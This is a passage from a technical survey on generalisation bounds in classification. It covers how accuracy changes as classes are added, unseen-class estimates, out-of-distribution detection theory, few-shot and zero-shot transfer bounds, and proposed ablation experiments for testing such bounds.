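Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, study a similar problem in which every person is a class. They fit a two-parameter formula to the accuracy in small groups and use it to predict the accuracy in larger ones. Across 476 curves, including some for faces, location records and writing style, the typical error was 5.1 percentage points for groups ten times larger. Their proof covers only exact matching on fixed information such as a birth date, so the results for machine-learning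 methods are empirical.

In one illustration, accuracy is 99% with 100 people and 80% with 1,000, and the forecast for 10,000 is about 21%. A marginal classifier with randomly drawn classes could not have expected accuracies of 99% and 80% at those sizes. Its expected accuracy with k classes is the average of C^(k−1), where C is the probability that the correct class outscores a randomly drawn wrong one. If the average of C^99 is 0.99, the average of C^999 must be at least 0.99^(999/99), or about 90%. Measured accuracy far below this limit is evidence that one of the assumptions has failed.

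### When the assumptions fail

In the real-data tests by Slavutsky and Benjamini, the initial classes were a random subset of the full set, so they came from the same class distribution by design. Teams rarely add classes this way. They may begin with common or easily recognised classes and add rare or similar ones later. Zheng and colleagues warn that class hierarchies and very uneven class frequencies both break the sampling assumption.

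Suppose the correct label for a dog photograph has a 99.99% chance of outscoring a random animal (C = 0.9999), but only a 97% chance of outscoring each closely related breed. With 100 random animals, the formula predicts 99% accuracy on such photographs. If 90 of the classes are instead new, closely related dog breeds and their scores are independent, the accuracy is about 6%.

The formula also assumes a constant number of training examples per class. If m stays fixed as classes are added, each score depends on fewer examples and C may fall, so an experiment has to vary the number of classes and the number of images per class separately.

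Most ordinary training methods don't meet the requirement that scores stay the same. Zheng and colleagues note that neural networks, logistic regression with many classes, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods are not marginal classifiers. Retraining a network on new classes changes its internal features, which changes the scores of the old classes. In the 2016 experiments, extrapolation worked badly for neural networks. The CIFAR-100 test avoided this problem by using a network already trained on ImageNet, keeping its features fixed, and scoring each image by its distance from the class averages.

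Slavutsky and Benjamini report good preliminary results for logistic regression, even though it breaks the rule. They expect a network that adapts its features to new classes to be more accurate than the forecast for fixed features. The difference would measure how much the adaptation helped.

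## Classes that were never in the training set

A class with no training examples may belong to the data distribution D but be so rare that it did not appear in the sample, or it may never occur under D. Ordinary generalisation bounds cover the rare class but not the one outside D.

### Rare classes that the sample missed

Suppose an automatic camera in a rainforest takes 10,000 photographs, and 300 species appear in exactly one photograph each. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, predicts how often a new photograph will show a species missing from the sample. It divides the number of classes seen exactly once by the number of examples, here 300/10,000, or 3%.

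This works because we can remove any one of the 10,000 photographs and treat it as new. For 300 of them, the species appears in none of the other 9,999.

A classifier that can name only the species it has seen will get all such new photographs wrong, so its true error is at least about 3%. If it makes no training errors, any valid bound on its generalisation gap must also be at least about 3 percentage points.

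More data reduces the share of new examples whose class is missing from the training set, at a rate that depends on how quickly class frequencies fall. If the j-th most common class has a frequency proportional to 1/j², the missing share falls as 1/√m, where m is the training-set size, so 16 times as much data reduces it by a factor of 4. If the frequency is proportional to 1/j^1.5, the share falls as 1/∛m, and the same increase reduces it by a factor of only 2.5. A bound that depends only on m and a fixed set of models H falls at the same rate in both cases.

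The Good–Turing estimate requires an i.i.d. sample from D. Many benchmarks don't provide one, because their builders choose the classes first and then collect a fixed number of images for each. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so no class appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. That zero doesn't measure how often users will submit images from other classes, such as giraffes.

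### Long-tailed data

In long-tailed data, many individually rare cases make up a substantial share of the total. These cases may be whole classes or unusual kinds of a common class, such as cats photographed from below. When one of them appears only once in the training set, the learner can't tell whether it is a useful rare case or a mistake. Vitaly Feldman proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that on long-tailed data, a learner that fails to fit these single examples has a higher true error than one that memorises them.

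An extension of the Good–Turing estimate gives the share of new examples that will come from classes seen exactly once in training. This share is about twice the number of classes seen exactly twice, divided by m, the number of training examples. If 10,000 training photographs include 300 species seen once and 100 seen twice, the 300 species will make up about 2% of new photographs. Memorising their labels can therefore reduce the error by at most about 2 percentage points.

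Memorising the labels raises a compression bound by far more than that. With 1,000 possible species, storing 300 labels takes about 3,000 bits. For 10,000 examples, those bits alone would make the complexity term of the Occam's razor bound about 0.32. So memorisation can improve a model while making its bound much worse.

### Detecting an unknown class

A class outside the distribution D has no effect on the true loss. Suppose a network that recognises ten animals has a true error of 5%, and 20% of the photographs it is given in use show an eleventh animal, which it always mislabels. Its error in use is then 0.8 × 5% + 20%, or 24%, regardless of how many photographs of the first ten animals were in the training set. A guarantee for the eleventh animal needs an assumption that links it to the other ten.

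The least ambitious goal is to recognise that an input belongs to none of the known classes, without naming its class. The model can also answer "unknown", but it trains only on known classes. Researchers call this open-set learning or out-of-distribution detection.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, proved a bound by inventing an unknown class. They scatter artificial points across the input space and label those far from the training data "unknown". The difference between the risk estimated this way and the true risk is at most

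sampling terms + α · (discrepancy + Λ)

Here α is the weight given to unknown classes. The discrepancy and Λ correspond to the divergence and λ in the domain-adaptation bound, with the artificial unknown inputs as the source and the real ones as the target. More data shrinks only the sampling terms.

The extra terms disappear, and the model's risk approaches the best possible at a rate close to 1/√m, under the further assumption that H contains a model that perfectly separates known from unknown inputs over the whole input space. Training data can't confirm this assumption because they contain no unknown inputs. In a two-dimensional test, accuracy approached 100% at about 15,000 examples, but the unknown test points came from a uniform distribution, much like the artificial points used in training.

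Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when any algorithm can succeed. If a share α of inputs is unknown, a model's risk is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_known(h) + α · R_unknown(h)

Training data from known classes carry no information about α, so the algorithm must do well for every α at once. This is possible only if

lowest R_α = (1 − α) · lowest R_known + α · lowest R_unknown

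where each "lowest" is taken over all models in H. In other words, a single model must be able to come close to the best result on known inputs and the best result on unknown inputs.

Suppose the only known class is horses, the unknown class is donkeys, and 10% of the photographs of each are so blurred that the animals look identical. H contains a model that accepts everything and one that rejects everything, so both terms on the right are zero. But no model can classify the blurred photographs of both animals correctly, so the left side is above zero and the condition fails.

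The best rule accepts blurred photographs if 10% of inputs are donkeys and rejects them if 90% are, with a risk of 1% in either case. The training set contains only horses and looks the same in both cases. Whatever the algorithm does with blurred photographs, and however many photographs of horses it trains on, its risk will be at least 4 percentage points above the best in one of the two cases.

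Fang and colleagues used this condition to prove that detection is impossible in general if known and unknown inputs may overlap. Even without overlap, it is impossible for many sets of models. No algorithm succeeds on every non-overlapping pair of distributions if H has a finite VC dimension, can reject any given input, and contains models that accept arbitrarily many inputs. A finite VC dimension is sufficient for ordinary two-class learning.

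For fully connected networks, they proved that some architecture can succeed on all non-overlapping pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the result has little practical use. There are about 10^7,398 possible 32-by-32-pixel colour images. With one known class, the theorem for finite input spaces requires H to contain almost every way of dividing those images into known and unknown, which no real network can represent.

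Limiting the possible distributions gives more encouraging results. For instance, detection is learnable at a rate close to 1/√m if H has a finite Natarajan dimension, some model makes no errors, and known and unknown inputs together cover a fixed region without very dense or thin patches. It is also learnable in a bounded input space if unknown inputs always lie more than some fixed distance from known ones. MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs are plausibly that far apart. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are much more alike, and Fang and colleagues call a theory for such cases an open question.

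### Letting the sample size depend on the distribution

These impossibility results concern uniform learnability, which requires one sample size to be enough for every distribution in the collection. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) also considers non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm may keep collecting examples until it has enough for the distribution it faces. Several negative results become positive under this definition.

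| Assumption about known and unknown inputs | Sample size may depend on the distribution | One sample size for all |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| They are more than a distance τ apart | Learnable | Learnable if the known region has a limited width |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them varies smoothly | Learnable | Learnable if the known region has a limited width |
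| They never overlap, and the known region is convex | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and the known inputs have a density | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |

If every unknown input lies more than τ from every known input, a classifier can accept a new input when it lies within τ of some training example and reject it otherwise. This rule never accepts an unknown input, but it can wrongly reject known inputs from regions the training set doesn't cover. A team can measure that error with fresh examples of the known classes and collect more training examples until the error is small.

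Limiting the width of the known region also limits how many examples the method needs, but that limit can still be enormous. Covering a region of width R with balls of radius τ can take roughly (R/τ)^d balls in d dimensions. If R is ten times τ, that is about 100 balls in two dimensions and 10^20 in twenty dimensions.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that if known and unknown inputs are assumed only not to overlap, every algorithm has an expected risk of at least α(1 − α) for some pair of distributions. This negative result is stronger than the one Fang and colleagues proved, because it holds for any H and any sample size. An unknown class may be concentrated on a single point in the middle of the known region, and no finite sample can rule out every such point. With 10% of inputs unknown, the lower bound is 9%, while a model that knows only one class and never rejects an input has a risk of at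 most 10%.

Detection therefore depends on an assumption about distance or smoothness. A team must know τ in advance, and it can't learn from photographs of known classes how close a future class will be. The team could leave out each known class in turn and measure its distance from the rest, but this helps only if future classes resemble the current ones. If new classes become more similar to the known ones, such as donkeys instead of lorries for a horse detector, the method may accept every donkey as a horse without warning.

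### Learning features from many classes

If a team can collect a few examples of each new class, it can reuse a network trained on other classes. The last layer assigns the old classes, so the team removes it and keeps the network's internal features. For each new class, the team averages the features of the labelled examples, which may number only one or five. It then assigns every new input to the class with the nearest average.

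In *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) explain why this can work. Late in training, the features of images from the same class often gather tightly around their average, a pattern other researchers had named neural collapse. Galanti and colleagues measure it by dividing the variance within a class by the squared distance between two class averages. If the variance is 1 and the averages are 10 apart, the ratio is 0.01.

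Their theory, like the accuracy forecasts described earlier, treats the old and new classes as independent draws from one class distribution. If there were enough old classes, features that separate most pairs of them should also separate most pairs of new ones.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, turned this into a bound on the error itself. Let the original training set have l classes with r examples each, so that m = l · r. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected error on a task with k new classes is at most

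(k − 1) · [ V + A · ( n²/√r + 1/√l ) ]

V is the average variance ratio on the training data. A grows with the product of the layers' Frobenius norms and shrinks as the smallest distance between class averages increases.

The proof first reduces the k-class task to pairs of classes, which gives the factor k − 1. It then replaces pairs of new classes with pairs of old ones, which adds a term of order 1/√l, and replaces the old classes' distributions with their training examples, which adds a term of order n²/√r. Finally, it bounds the training error for each pair by the variance ratio.

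This bound depends on how the training images are divided among classes as well as on how many there are. Suppose a team has 100 images of each of ten classes and increases its data 16-fold. If it collects 1,600 images of each of the same ten classes, n²/√r falls to a quarter of its value and 1/√l stays the same. If it instead collects 100 images of each of 160 classes, only 1/√l falls to a quarter. Both cases assume that V and A don't change, although norms often grow with the training set, as they did on MNIST.

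The factor n² makes the bound worse when there are more examples of each new class, an odd effect that Galanti and colleagues attribute to their method of proof. They call the bound non-vacuous in their abstract but typically loose in the main text, and the constants support the second description. For five new classes, 64 old ones, and a ten-layer network with 256 features, the 1/√l term alone is above 25,000, even with the most favourable possible ratio of norms to distances. Reducing it to 1 would take more than 200 billion old classes.

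The experimental results match the direction of the bound. In the 2021 paper, Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 randomly chosen classes. With more training classes, the features of those classes clustered less tightly, but the features of new classes clustered more tightly and accuracy on the new classes rose. Each class in one of the datasets has 600 images, so adding classes probably also increased the total number of images, and the improvement can't be credited to the number of classes alone.

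As with the accuracy forecasts, the class assumption holds for a random split but may fail for future classes. Results on two benchmarks built from CIFAR-100 suggest how much a shift in classes might reduce accuracy. CIFAR-FS splits the classes at random, while FC-100 keeps related classes together, so its test classes come from groups absent from training. With five new classes per task and five examples of each, the best version of Galanti and colleagues' method was 82.9% accurate on CIFAR-FS and 56.9% on FC-100.

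The shift probably doesn't explain the whole 26-point difference. The 20 test classes in FC-100 come from only four groups, so the classes in a task are often similar and would be hard to tell apart even without the shift.

Even a small shift can affect many tasks. If 10% of new classes are of a kind that the old class distribution never produced, a task with five random classes has a 41% chance of including at least one such class. The theorem does not bound the error on those tasks.

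### Recognising a class from its description

In zero-shot prediction, the model gets a description of the new class but no labelled examples. Handwritten words are a simple case, because a word's spelling describes its appearance. *A statistical approach to bias in zero-shot learning* (2026), by Chew, Chanda and colleagues, uses a network that converts an image of a word into 769 numbers representing its letters and their shapes. A program calculates the same kind of numbers from the spelling of each word in the vocabulary, and the word with the closest match is the prediction.

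The link between old and new words is their shared alphabet, which anyone can check. Even so, an earlier version of this method was about 93% accurate on words from the training set and 77% on other words, because it tended to choose training words. Overall accuracy would therefore be about 91% if a tenth of the words were new and 85% if half were. Chew and colleagues reduce the bias by first estimating whether a word is new and then searching only among words of that kind. They report relative improvements of over 20% on new words.

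For photographs, the descriptions usually come from captions. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with their captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "photo of a cat", and the model assigns the photograph to the class whose prompt matches it best. CLIP raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 11.5% to 76.2%. The classes may not be unseen, however, since the captioned images used for pretraining can include many examples of them.

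Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, treat this as a prediction in two steps, from image to caption and from caption to label. They compare it with the best direct prediction of the label from the image. Up to a constant, the mean squared difference between the two is at most

residual dependence + prompt bias

Residual dependence measures how much the image still reveals about the label once the caption is known. It is zero if the image and the label are conditionally independent given the caption. Suppose photographs show two equally common species of mushroom that look different, but every caption reads "a mushroom in the woods". The direct prediction is always right, while the two-step prediction gives each species a probability of one half. The residual dependence is 1 and the mean squared difference is 0.25.

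Prompt bias measures how badly the prompts represent the relation between captions and labels. "Photo of a crane" is a poor prompt for the bird if most captions that mention cranes describe building sites.

If both terms are zero, the only remaining error comes from the limited number of pretraining pairs and prompts. For one family of methods, the squared error from pretraining falls at a rate between 1/√N and 1/N, where N is the number of pairs. Without conditional independence, more pretraining data of the same kind can't remove the rest of the error.

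Checking these conditions requires images with both captions and labels. Mehta and Harchaoui used a set of ImageNet photographs with their original captions and replaced the 18 standard prompts with real captions from each class. With about ten captions per class, accuracy was higher than with the standard prompts. It levelled off at about 100 captions per class, and the gain reached almost 15 percentage points in one test. But a truly new class has no labelled captions. A language model can write descriptions instead, although for flowers, the single prompt "a photo of a ___, a type of flower" often did better.

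The theory also assumes that a given image has the same distribution of captions in pretraining and in use. The distribution of images may differ, but this weakens the guarantee. If some kind of image is 100 times more common in use than in pretraining, one version of the argument allows the squared error to be up to 100 times larger than in pretraining. If that kind never occurred in pretraining, this version gives no guarantee. A shift towards finer classes, such as variants of an aircraft, can also increase the residual dependence, because captions rarely mention such details.

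Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, bound retrieval performance in terms of pretraining loss. They measure retrieval by the probability that a relevant caption ranks above an irrelevant one. This probability falls short of its best achievable value by at most a constant times the square root of the excess pretraining loss, which is the loss minus its minimum. Cutting the excess loss to a quarter therefore halves the bound on the shortfall.

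In pretraining, the model compares each matching pair with many mismatched ones, and CLIP used 32,768 of these. Using more mismatched examples improves results in practice, but earlier bounds grew with their number, either in proportion or logarithmically. Li and colleagues correct this trend by measuring the loss against all possible mismatches, so that using more mismatched examples gives a better estimate. For training without labels, their bound is of order 1/√a + 1/√N, where a is the number of mismatched examples and N the number of matching pairs.

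This result concerns average retrieval on the pretraining distribution, so it guarantees little for rare classes. Suppose a class makes up 0.1% of the images, and the model ranks its captions at random when perfect ranking is possible. The shortfall for that class is 0.5, but it adds only 0.0005 to the average shortfall. High accuracy on pairs is also a poor guide to accuracy among many classes, as it is for marginal classifiers.

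## Ablations that would test a bound fairly

When a team enlarges its training set, it often changes the number of examples, their source, the set of classes and the number of training steps at the same time. If a bound then fails to track the measured generalisation gap, nobody can tell which change caused the failure. An ablation changes one factor and holds the others fixed. The new design proposed below has three parts, which separately vary the training-set size m, the source of the data and the classes. Researchers have already run pieces of it, but usually to compare models or pretraining data, not to test a bound.

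### More data from the same distribution

The team can set aside a test set from one large pool of labelled examples and shuffle the rest once. It then trains on the first 1,000 examples, followed by the first 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000. If the pool is an i.i.d. sample from D, so is each of these training sets, and only m, the training set size, changes. Each set contains the smaller ones, which reduces the noise in comparisons between sizes. However, one unusual shuffle can distort the whole curve, so the team should repeat all the runs with several new shuffles.

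Dziugaite and colleagues drew smaller training sets from larger ones in this way, over an eightfold range. A wider range makes it easier to tell slopes apart. Suppose the gap falls as m^−0.3 and a bound falls as m^−0.5. With 8 times as much data, the ratio of the bound to the gap falls by 34%, which noise could partly hide, but with 256 times as much, it falls by 67%.

This ratio is a convenient score because it stays constant if the bound tracks the gap. A line fitted to its logarithm against ln m should then have a slope near zero. A slope between −0.05 and 0.05 means the ratio changes by at most about a third over the 256-fold range. That threshold is arbitrary, so researchers should fix it before they see the results.

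The experiment needs at least two tasks whose gaps fall at clearly different measured rates, because a bound proportional to 1/√m looks good on any task whose gap happens to fall at about that rate, as the parameter-count bound did on MNIST. It also needs a control with random labels. With ten equally common classes, a network that memorises random labels has a gap of about 90 points at every m, so a valid bound on the gap must stay at or above that level.

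Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) built a suitable pool, CIFAR-5m, in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*. It contains 6 million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10, sampled from a generator trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled by a classifier that is 98.5% accurate. Because the images are independent draws from one fixed generator, the i.i.d. assumption holds more exactly than it does for most photographs. With a million test images, the standard error of a 5% error rate is only about 0.02 percentage points.

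### Reused data and fresh data

Training-set size also affects how often the network sees each example. To measure this effect, Nakkiran and colleagues trained pairs of networks for the same number of steps. One network saw 50,000 CIFAR-5m images 100 times each, and the other saw 5 million images once each. Everything else was the same. They split the first network's test error into two parts:

test error with reused data = test error with fresh data + bootstrap error

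The bootstrap error is the difference in test error between a network trained on reused examples and one trained on fresh examples. The Deep Bootstrap Framework measures test error with the soft-error, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, the two test errors were often within 3% of each other. The result also held when networks learned to tell hunting dogs from birds in real photographs. That experiment compared 120 passes through 10,000 images with fewer than eight passes through all 155,000, using random crops and flips to vary the repeated images.

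For a fixed set of models H, a bound proportional to 1/√m is ten times smaller for 5 million images than for 50,000. Yet the two networks have nearly the same test error. Their gaps are very different because only the network that reuses images fits its training set closely. A bound could therefore track the gap well in this experiment and still predict test error poorly.

Nakkiran and colleagues stopped training both networks when the one that reused data reached 1% training error. Larger training sets delayed this point, so the networks had longer to improve. This delay explained more of the benefit of extra data than the fall in bootstrap error did.

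The bootstrap error was larger with small training sets and without random crops and flips. It was large in an ordinary linear regression with 20 examples in 1,000 dimensions, and it can be large when test error rises and falls again during training. Even when the error rates agreed, the cross-entropy loss on test images differed greatly, because repeated training kept increasing the weights and made the network overconfident. The result therefore doesn't automatically carry over to language models, whose bounds usually limit this loss.

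If a model sees every example only once, it is already training on fresh data, so the bootstrap error is zero by definition. The loss on each new batch, measured before the model trains on it, is an unbiased estimate of the model's true loss at that moment. The generalisation gap is usually tiny, so bounding it explains little. It is still unclear why the loss falls as fast as it does on fresh data, and what happens when the distribution changes.

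Early large language models mostly trained this way, but *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes a return to repeated data. Microsoft's Phi-4 model, for instance, gained from up to 12 passes through synthetic text. Several recent studies measure what a repeated example is worth:

- *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) compares repeated training with one pass through the same text and with fresh text at equal compute. The number of passes at which repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones grows with the number of tokens per parameter, and hardly depends on model size.
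- *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) calculates how much fresh data would give the same validation loss in one pass. Each repetition was worth more when the original dataset was larger.
- *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) studies networks that predict the forces between atoms. With 100 passes through the data, the power law for one-pass training broke down, but random transformations of the examples restored it.

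*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for the same number of updates, many passes through a small set of worked reasoning examples can produce a better model than one pass through a larger set. The proposed design should therefore include runs that keep the examples fixed and vary only the number of passes.

### The same amount of data from different sources

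The second part of the proposal fixes m and changes where the examples come from. Choose two sources, A and B, with the same classes. Train on 50,000 examples from A alone, then replace 25%, 50%, 75% and finally all of them with examples from B. One test set from each source is enough, because the loss on any mixture is a weighted average:

L_mix = (1 − s) · L_A + s · L_B

where s is the share of B in the training set. If the team cares only about source A, it should plot the shift term L_A − L_mix separately from the gap on the mixture.

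A few more runs can separate the effects of quantity and source. Increasing the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 examples of A shows the effect of more data. Replacing 37,500 of those examples with examples of B then shows the effect of the source at the same m. The hospital study described earlier made a similar comparison when it added equal numbers of cases from near and distant hospitals.

Nakkiran and colleagues report the two endpoints of such an experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 on 50,000 images from either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-5m and tested each model on both datasets.

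| Training source | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-5m |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-5m | 11.0% | 10.6% |

A bound that depends only on m and H is the same for both networks, but their errors on their own sources are 5.0% and 10.6%. The CIFAR-10 network also does better on CIFAR-5m, so training data from the target source is not always best. Wrong labels in CIFAR-5m may partly explain this.

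Differences in labelling are a common problem in such experiments. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, assembled four sets of images for the same 100 ImageNet classes, which are useful for testing mixtures. But only two of the sets have human labels, and only one has roughly equal numbers of images per class. Mixing a human-labelled set with one of the others would change label accuracy as well as the photographs. A fair test would use the two human-labelled sets and draw equal numbers of images from each class.

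Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, held the amount of pretraining data fixed at 150,000 images and drew them from one of four sources: ImageNet, the wildlife collection iNaturalist, the image generator Stable Diffusion, or computer-drawn fractals. They then trained the networks further on automatic-camera photographs of 182 animal species and tested them on photographs from familiar and new cameras. Their main measure, effective robustness, is how much better a network does on new cameras than its score on familiar ones would predict. Effective robustness was similar for the first three sources and clearly lower for fractals.

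When a dataset's size and source change together, their effects are hard to separate. In *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024), pretraining on a varied mix of medical datasets beat pretraining on RadImageNet on 7 of 11 tasks, even though RadImageNet is more than twice as large. The mix also had fewer classes, between 57 and 66 compared with 165. Size alone is therefore a poor guide, but the comparison doesn't show which of the other differences mattered.

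### Classes, examples per class and total size

The effect of the number of classes is harder to isolate. A training set with k classes and r examples per class has m = k · r examples in total, so no experiment can vary one of these numbers alone. For example, an experiment that goes from 100 classes with 1,000 images each to 1,000 classes can keep the total at 100,000 images by using 100 per class, or it can keep 1,000 per class and let the total grow to 1,000,000.

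| Comparison | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1,000 with 1,000 × 100 | Ten times as many classes, a tenth of the images per class | How best to divide a fixed budget of 100,000 images |
| 100 × 1,000 with 1,000 × 1,000 | Ten times as many classes and images in total | Adding classes without thinning out the old ones |
| 1,000 × 100 with 1,000 × 1,000 | Ten times as many images per class and in total | An ordinary learning curve for 1,000 classes |

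Only the last comparison keeps both D and the set of possible labels fixed, as an ordinary generalisation bound requires. A fourth training set, with 100 classes of 100 images, would show whether adding classes has the same effect when each class has few images. Some ImageNet classes have fewer than 1,000 images, so a real experiment might use 70 and 700 images per class instead of 100 and 1,000.

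The proposal scores every network on the same three test sets, containing the 100 old classes, the 900 new ones, and all 1,000. Each needs some care:

- **Old classes.** The team should score the 1,000-class networks twice, once with all its outputs and once with only the 100 old classes allowed. The difference shows how many errors come from having more possible answers.
- **New classes.** A network trained on 100 classes has no outputs for the other 900. The team can instead assign each test image to the nearest class average, as in the few-shot method described earlier, using the same five or so labelled images per new class for every network.
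- **All classes.** With its original outputs, the 100-class network gets at least 90% of this test wrong if the classes are equally common. Using nearest averages for all 1,000 classes gives a fairer comparison of what the networks learned.

The choice of old classes also matters, so the team should repeat the experiment with several random choices, and then with related classes grouped together, for example starting with vehicles and adding animals. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) points out that most tests of pretrained models use every class of the target dataset, with the same number of examples for each. Such tests can't show how performance depends on the number of classes or on rare ones.

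### Experiments with a fixed number of images

Several studies have divided a fixed number of images among different numbers of classes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the most complete version in *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training*. They pretrained networks on 1,000 to 100,000 ImageNet images from 2 to 1,000 classes, then froze the features and trained a new last layer for each of six other tasks. With 50,000 images, pretraining on 200 classes instead of 1,000 lowered the error from 29.2% to 26.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.0% to 59.1% on dog breeds. Pretraining on very few classes also worked badly.

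They also proved a bound on the new task's excess error, which has the form

A/√r + B/√k + C/√m + D

where A, B, C and D don't depend on the number of images or classes (this D is a constant, not the data distribution). For a fixed m, the sum is smallest at k = (B/A)√m, so ten times as many images call for about 3.2 times as many classes. They estimated the ratio from three pretraining sets of 5,000 images and used it to choose 190 classes for a set of 50,000. The resulting CIFAR-10 error was 26.3%, almost the same as the best result from a direct search.

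This agreement is weaker evidence for the bound than it looks. The error hardly changed between 169 and 200 classes, so the prediction did not have to be precise. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the constants to measured errors, so the agreement tests the formula's shape and not the guarantee. The A/√r term comes from a loose step in the proof, which treats one image from each class as a single observation. All m images are independent, so a sharper argument would probably give 1/√m. The formula would then predict that more classes are always better at a fixed m, contrary to the experiment.

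Ramanujan and colleagues made the same trade with totals of 60,000 and 300,000 images. Using a quarter as many classes, with four times as many images in each, made no difference to effective robustness. This is compatible with the result from Zhang and colleagues, who measured accuracy. Effective robustness compares a network's scores on familiar and new cameras, so it can stay the same while both scores change.

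Ramanujan and colleagues also removed the classes most similar to the final task from the pretraining data. They pretrained some networks only on ImageNet's animal classes and others only on its roughly 600 object classes, with about 600,000 images in each set. Both groups were equally robust when later trained to classify animals, although the animal group had slightly higher scores. Animals that happened to appear in the object photographs probably don't explain the equal robustness, since only about 1% of images in a carefully labelled sample contained both an animal and an object class.

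Relabelling the same photographs is another way to separate the effects of labels and images. When Ramanujan and colleagues merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into broader ones, robustness fell slightly at 232 classes, stayed about the same down to 37, and fell again at 17. Zhang and colleagues grouped a fixed set of images into different numbers of clusters and used the clusters as labels. More clusters generally gave a lower error, and the earlier trade-off did not appear. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on which images the training set contains, as well as on k and r.

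An older study, *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification* (2020), provides a test of the few-shot bound from Galanti and colleagues. It divides 38,400 images among different numbers of classes. On ImageNet data, 384 classes with 100 images each gave about 5% better performance on new classes than 64 classes with 600 images each. The part of the bound that depends on these numbers is n²/√r + 1/√l, where n is the number of labelled examples per new class, r the number of images per class and l the number of classes. Moving from 64 to 384 classes raises this part from about 1.1 to 2.6 with five labelled examples, but lowers it from 0.17 to 0.15 with one. If the other quantities in the bound stay the same, which would have to be measured, the five-example version wrongly predicts worse performance with more classes.

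In the most recent study of this kind, *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training classes in collections of cars, birds, products and clothing. They measured how often an image from an unseen class had a nearest neighbour of the same class. This rate rose with more classes, but the number of images grew in proportion, so either could be the cause. A simple control would use all the classes with a quarter of the images in each.

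Yoo and colleagues also added ImageNet classes to each collection. Adding all of them gave no clear advantage over adding only related ones, although it added many more images. Their theory, which covers a simplified network after one training step, suggests this is because a training class improves the features only for inputs that resemble it. A formula that contains only k, r and m cannot distinguish useful classes from irrelevant ones.

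### Choices that can decide the result

**When to stop training.** With batches of 128, 100 passes take about 3,900 steps for 5,000 images and 39,000 steps for 50,000. If a bound depends on the size of the weights, it may rise because of the extra steps rather than the extra data. Fixing the number of steps at 39,000 gives the smaller set 1,000 passes, and the network's weights may keep growing long after it has fitted the data. Stopping every run at the same training loss avoids both problems, but the number of steps then varies with the size of the training set.

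The proposal compares networks at equal training loss for the main result and at equal training steps as a check. Networks with different numbers of classes may not be able to reach the same loss, in which case the team should report training loss alongside the gap. Ramanujan and colleagues always pretrained for 90 passes over the data, so larger datasets also meant more training steps. Their finding that the amount of data matters most for robustness therefore includes the effect of those extra steps.

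**Whether to retune the settings.** In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), the measured benefit of pretraining depended heavily on the learning rate. The first comparison used a rate of 0.00001 for pretrained models and 0.0003 for untrained ones. Pretraining appeared useless, because the pretrained models reached 33.6% accuracy and the untrained ones 34.3%. When both used the same rate, pretraining gave an advantage of 11.7 percentage points at the lower rate and 3.0 points at the higher one.

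A setting that suits 1,000 examples may not suit 256,000, so the fairest approach is to search the same number of settings at every size, using separate validation data. If the bound's reference distribution or code depends on the settings, a union bound can cover the search, and trying 20 settings adds only ln 20, or about 3, to the numerator. The team should also repeat the experiment with a second optimiser, since *Position* found that switching optimisers can change a measure's slope while the test error barely moves.

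**Which network the bound covers.** Tan and colleagues point out that a compression bound guarantees generalisation for the compressed network, not the original one. Suppose a deployed network has a test error of 6%, its compressed version has 14%, and the bound on the compressed version is 17%. The bound is 3 points above the compressed network's error but 11 points above the deployed network's. Plotting all three numbers against m shows whether a poor trend comes from the bound or from the compression.

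### What would count for or against a bound

Most of the proposed experiments test whether a bound tracks the gap, not whether it is valid.

| Experiment | Evidence for the bound | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nested samples from several tasks | The ratio of bound to gap stays nearly constant on every task | The bound rises, or falls at the same rate on tasks with different slopes |
| Random labels, ten classes | The bound stays at 90% or more | The bound falls below 90% |
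| New source, same m | The bound follows the gap on the mixture | The bound stays flat while that gap changes |
| More images for each of 1,000 classes | The ratio stays nearly constant | The bound and the gap change at different rates |
| More classes, same number of images in each | The bound and the gap change by a similar factor | The bound grows with k while the gap doesn't |
| Fixed budget, tested on new classes | A bound for new classes ranks the training sets correctly | It favours the training set that gives worse features |

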